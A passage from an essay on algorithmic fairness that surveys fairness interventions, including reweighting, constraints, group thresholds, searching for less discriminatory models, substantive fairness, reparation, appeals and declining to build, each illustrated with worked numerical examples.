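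*Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveys 58 works critical of fairness research and lists the "predatory inclusion" of marginalised groups among their main themes. Xiang and colleagues similarly warn that collecting more data from some groups can add to the excessive attention those groups already receive.

A more accurate system can also harm the people it was meant to include. Suppose better data halve the share of police searches that wrongly match an innocent person from a minority group. If the police then trust the system more and so run three times as many searches, the number of wrong matches rises by half. This objection is strong for systems that people have reason to avoid, such as police face recognition, but much weaker for a cancer test, where the people missing from the data may go undiagnosed.

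One proposed remedy is to give communities control of their data, because individual consent doesn't fully protect a group when a few members can hand over information that affects everyone. The CARE principles, which Indigenous researchers published in 2020, stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, had already shown how such control could work. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori speech for the broadcaster in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition software, and it licenses data only for uses that benefit Māori.

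Te Hiku Media shows that a community can build useful technology while keeping its data, but that community had an established institution that people trusted. Wheelchair users or people with darker skin have no single organization to grant or refuse permission for them, and members of any group may disagree about who should. Controlling one collection also doesn't give a community control over recordings that companies have already copied from the web.

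### Changing the model

Developers can try to narrow gaps before, during or after training. The simplest method before training is reweighting. In a common version, by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders (2012), each case from group *a* with label *y* gets the weight

P(*A* = *a*) × P(*Y* = *y*) / P(*A* = *a*, *Y* = *y*).

This weighting makes group and label independent in the weighted data, so the model can't learn that one group has the outcome more often. The formula gives the weights of 1.25 and 0.83 in the Amsterdam example. The weighting suits cases where the recorded difference between groups comes from prejudice, but if the difference is real, the model will underestimate it.

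During training, a developer can add a constraint, such as a maximum gap between the groups' true positive rates. Another option is to minimise

error + *λ* × gap.

A larger *λ* narrows the gap but usually reduces accuracy. The constraint is enforced only on the training data, so the gap may be wider among new people. The model may also meet the constraint by levelling down, which helps neither group.

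After training a model, a developer can keep its scores unchanged and set a different threshold for each group. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro (2016) tried this in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, using about 300,000 American credit scores from four racial groups. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of repaying. In this example, a true positive is a loan to somebody who would repay.

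| Rule for setting thresholds | Share of the highest possible profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

In this example, fairness thus costs between 7% and 30% of profit, depending on the criterion. In contrast, Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani (2021) greatly reduced disparities with almost no loss of accuracy in programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could help only a limited number of people. They did this by adjusting who was selected from each group. An organisation therefore has to measure the loss of accuracy for its own decision, rather than assume that a fairer model will be much less accurate.

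American law bars group-specific thresholds in employment tests. Green (2022) notes in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that setting a higher risk threshold for Black defendants would also be unlawful in many cases. Group-specific thresholds also don't make the scores more accurate, so a lender with poor data on Black applicants still couldn't tell which of them would repay.

Facebook's housing advertisements provide a rare test of such methods in use. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a case with the US Justice Department by agreeing to reduce differences between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who actually saw it. Basileal Imana and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements to check the new system. It reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The researchers designed an alternative that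 avoided this, which suggests that the problem was Meta's method rather than the goal of reducing the differences.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are all qualified for a job. One model wrongly rejects 10 men and 20 women, and another wrongly rejects 15 of each. Both models judge 85% of the applicants correctly, but only the first disadvantages women. Emily Black and colleagues propose that companies have a duty to search for alternatives like the second model. A company could train many models with different features and settings, discard those that are clearly less accurate than its current one, and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups from the rest.

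Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas (2024) describe four limits to this approach in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*:

- An alternative that looks better on past applicants may not be better for new ones. If a company tests 20 alternatives that are really no better, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking better, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The company should therefore check its choice on fresh data.
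- Some combinations of accuracy and equality are mathematically impossible. If two equally large groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, a model that selects the same share of both must be wrong about at least 15% of people.
- The search is what computer scientists call NP-hard, so no known method can quickly find the best alternative in every case.
- A model that meets the company's needs and narrows the gap can still leave customers worse off, including those in the disadvantaged group.

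The 15% in the second point follows from a lower bound on each group's error rate. A model that selects a share *s* of a group with base rate *p* must be wrong about at least a share |*s* − *p*| of that group. If *s* is the same in both groups, the two error rates add up to at least 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so their average is at least 15%.

Despite these limits, Laufer and colleagues also found that searches that require little computation often turn up models with less disparity. A company that can't find the best alternative therefore has a poor excuse for not looking for a better one. Their theorems can't answer the harder question of how much accuracy a company should have to give up to reduce disparity.

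### From formal to substantive fairness

All of these methods take the decision as given. Green argues that this is a mistake that makes the conflict between fairness criteria seem inescapable. Green calls the usual approach formal fairness because it is limited to whether an institution treats people consistently at the moment of decision. Substantive fairness also covers how the differences between groups arose and what happens to people after the decision.

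The difference is clearest with a perfect risk tool for deciding whom to release before trial. It would satisfy both calibration and equalized odds. But Black Americans have a higher average risk of being arrested again, which Green attributes to past and present discrimination, so the tool would still send a larger share of them to jail. Green's alternative has three steps:

1. Diagnose the inequality. In pretrial release, Green finds injustice both before the decision, in the conditions that raise the risk of crime in Black communities, and after it, in the harm that detention does. Detained defendants lose their freedom, are more likely to be convicted and have worse job prospects.
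2. Choose reforms for both. Better schools, welfare and housing can reduce the difference in risk, as can repealing laws that target minorities. Courts can also detain fewer people and respond to high risk with support.
3. Ask whether an algorithm would help. It might help clear old criminal records or find defendants who need support. It might also have no useful part to play.

If reforms made the groups' base rates equal, a model could satisfy all the criteria that the impossibility theorems show to be in conflict. Detaining fewer people leaves the conflict in place but makes it matter less. In the earlier example, two groups of 1,000 have false positive rates of 20% and 5%. If a court jails everyone the model flags, it needlessly jails 100 people in the first group and 40 in the second. If a new law exempts three-quarters of defendants from detention, and the model's error rates are the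 same among the rest, those numbers fall to 25 and 10. The first group's false positive rate is still four times the second's, but the court needlessly jails 105 fewer people.

Some evidence supports the second kind of reform. Green reports that several places stopped seeking detention for minor offences and non-violent felonies, and reoffending did not rise. Green also cites research finding that detention prevents some crime in the short term but makes defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect. The reforms didn't cover people charged with violence, so they don't show what would happen if courts released those defendants too.

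Green's argument achieves less than its title suggests. A judge deciding a case tomorrow can't wait for better schools, and any imperfect score the judge uses will still violate at least one criterion while base rates differ. Green admits that the approach offers no precise plan and that people will disagree about the first step, diagnosis. Supporters of risk tools, for example, tend to see no unjust hierarchy in pretrial decisions, so Green wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant say in the diagnosis. The method does help by preventing an agency from assuming that its only choice is between two thresholds.

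### Reparation and public consent

Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang go further in *Algorithmic reparation* (2021). They argue that fairness methods treat society as more equal than it is, and that systems should undo the harms of combined inequalities, such as those of race and gender. If a system can't do this, they think its makers should abandon it.

A hypothetical engineering firm has 100 engineers, 10 of them women, and each year replaces ten engineers chosen at random. Women are 30% of qualified applicants. If the firm hires them in that proportion, it will have about 18 women after five years. If it hires five women and five men each year, it will have about 26. The first policy treats current applicants equally, while the second tries to make up for past exclusion.

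Critics can object that the burden falls on male applicants who may have had no part in the exclusion, and American law would probably forbid the second policy. The proposal also doesn't specify how to measure what a group is owed or when that obligation has been met. The argument is theoretical, so there are no results to show how well it would work.

Narayanan objects to redistribution through algorithms on political grounds. Most Americans oppose redistributive policies, and Narayanan expects fierce resistance if experts introduce them as technical corrections. Narayanan therefore thinks fairness advocates should try to change public opinion. Narayanan reports that some in the field reply that persuasion takes too long and marginalised communities have already waited long enough. Narayanan does not dispute the moral merits of this reply but considers it bad strategy.

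The reply is strongest when a system fails to do what an institution has already committed to. A hospital that means to help its sickest patients can stop using cost as its measure of sickness without a public vote, and every month of delay denies somebody care. The reply is weaker when the remedy is compensation for centuries of discrimination, because that takes resources from others on a principle many of them reject. The recent American retreat from disparate-impact rules supports Narayanan's point about strategy, since a new administration quickly reversed policies that agencies had adopted. It also shows the value of legislation, because the same administration could not repeal Title VII on its own.

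### Appeals, explanations and participation

Appeals can correct errors that remain after every attempt to improve a model. They work best when people know why they were refused, because an applicant who learns that their income was recorded incorrectly can prove the mistake. Suppose a city compares two models. The simpler one wrongly refuses 500 people, and 40% of them win an appeal because staff can explain its decisions. The more accurate one wrongly refuses 450, but only 20% win an appeal because nobody can explain its decisions. After appeals, the simpler model leaves 300 people wrongly refused, and the more accurate one leaves 360.

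Narayanan has seen few attempts to measure the cost of appeals and human oversight, and argues that a small gain in accuracy isn't worth making them much more expensive. Explaining a decision to a trained official is easier than explaining it to the person affected. Narayanan imagines future systems that could explain their decisions, correct faulty records and pass unusual cases to a person. These systems would need their own tests, since a fluent explanation can be wrong.

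A right of appeal may do little to make people trust a system. In the surveys of benefit decisions mentioned earlier, described by the Max Planck Society, AI decisions were faster than human ones but carried a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. Telling some British respondents that they could appeal to a human official raised trust only slightly and did not change the basic reluctance of benefit recipients. Many British respondents preferred human caseworkers even if the AI was just as fast and accurate.

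The surveys measured trust, not how many wrong decisions an appeal would correct, so these results don't show that appeals are useless. The appeal was also hypothetical, and people might trust a real one more after seeing it work. But an agency shouldn't expect the promise of an appeal to win over people who object to the system itself.

The Max Planck researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in the design of such systems, but their surveys did not test this. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tested it in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with an American non-profit that delivers surplus food to charities. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff compared possible deliveries. The researchers built a model of each person's priorities and used these models to vote on where each donation should go. Participants considered the process fairer, and the distribution of food improved.

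The people in that project already agreed that somebody should deliver the food. Amsterdam's welfare council wanted the city to stop its project, but the city changed some features and continued. Participation can improve a system whose purpose people accept, but it does little for people who reject the purpose unless they can also stop the project.

### Declining to build

Sometimes the best decision is not to build a model. Weinberg describes critics of risk tools who would rather abolish cash bail and mandatory minimum sentences, reforms that don't require predicting anybody's behaviour. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by spending money on helping more people than on identifying the neediest.

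Suppose a city has £1 million for grants of £1,000, and 30% of applicants are in severe need. If it gives 1,000 grants at random, about 300 will go to people in severe need. If it spends £200,000 on a model, it can give only 800 grants, so the model is worth buying only if more than 37.5% of those grants go to people in severe need.

The main objection to declining to use a model is that the people who decide now may do worse. Narayanan cites a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which a model replaced judges' decisions about release before trial. Using the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. A court should expect smaller gains because real judges often depart from a model's advice. Even so, a court that rejects such a model and changes nothing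 else may keep people in jail who would have been released under it. Green answers that the court has other options, including no longer detaining people for minor offences.
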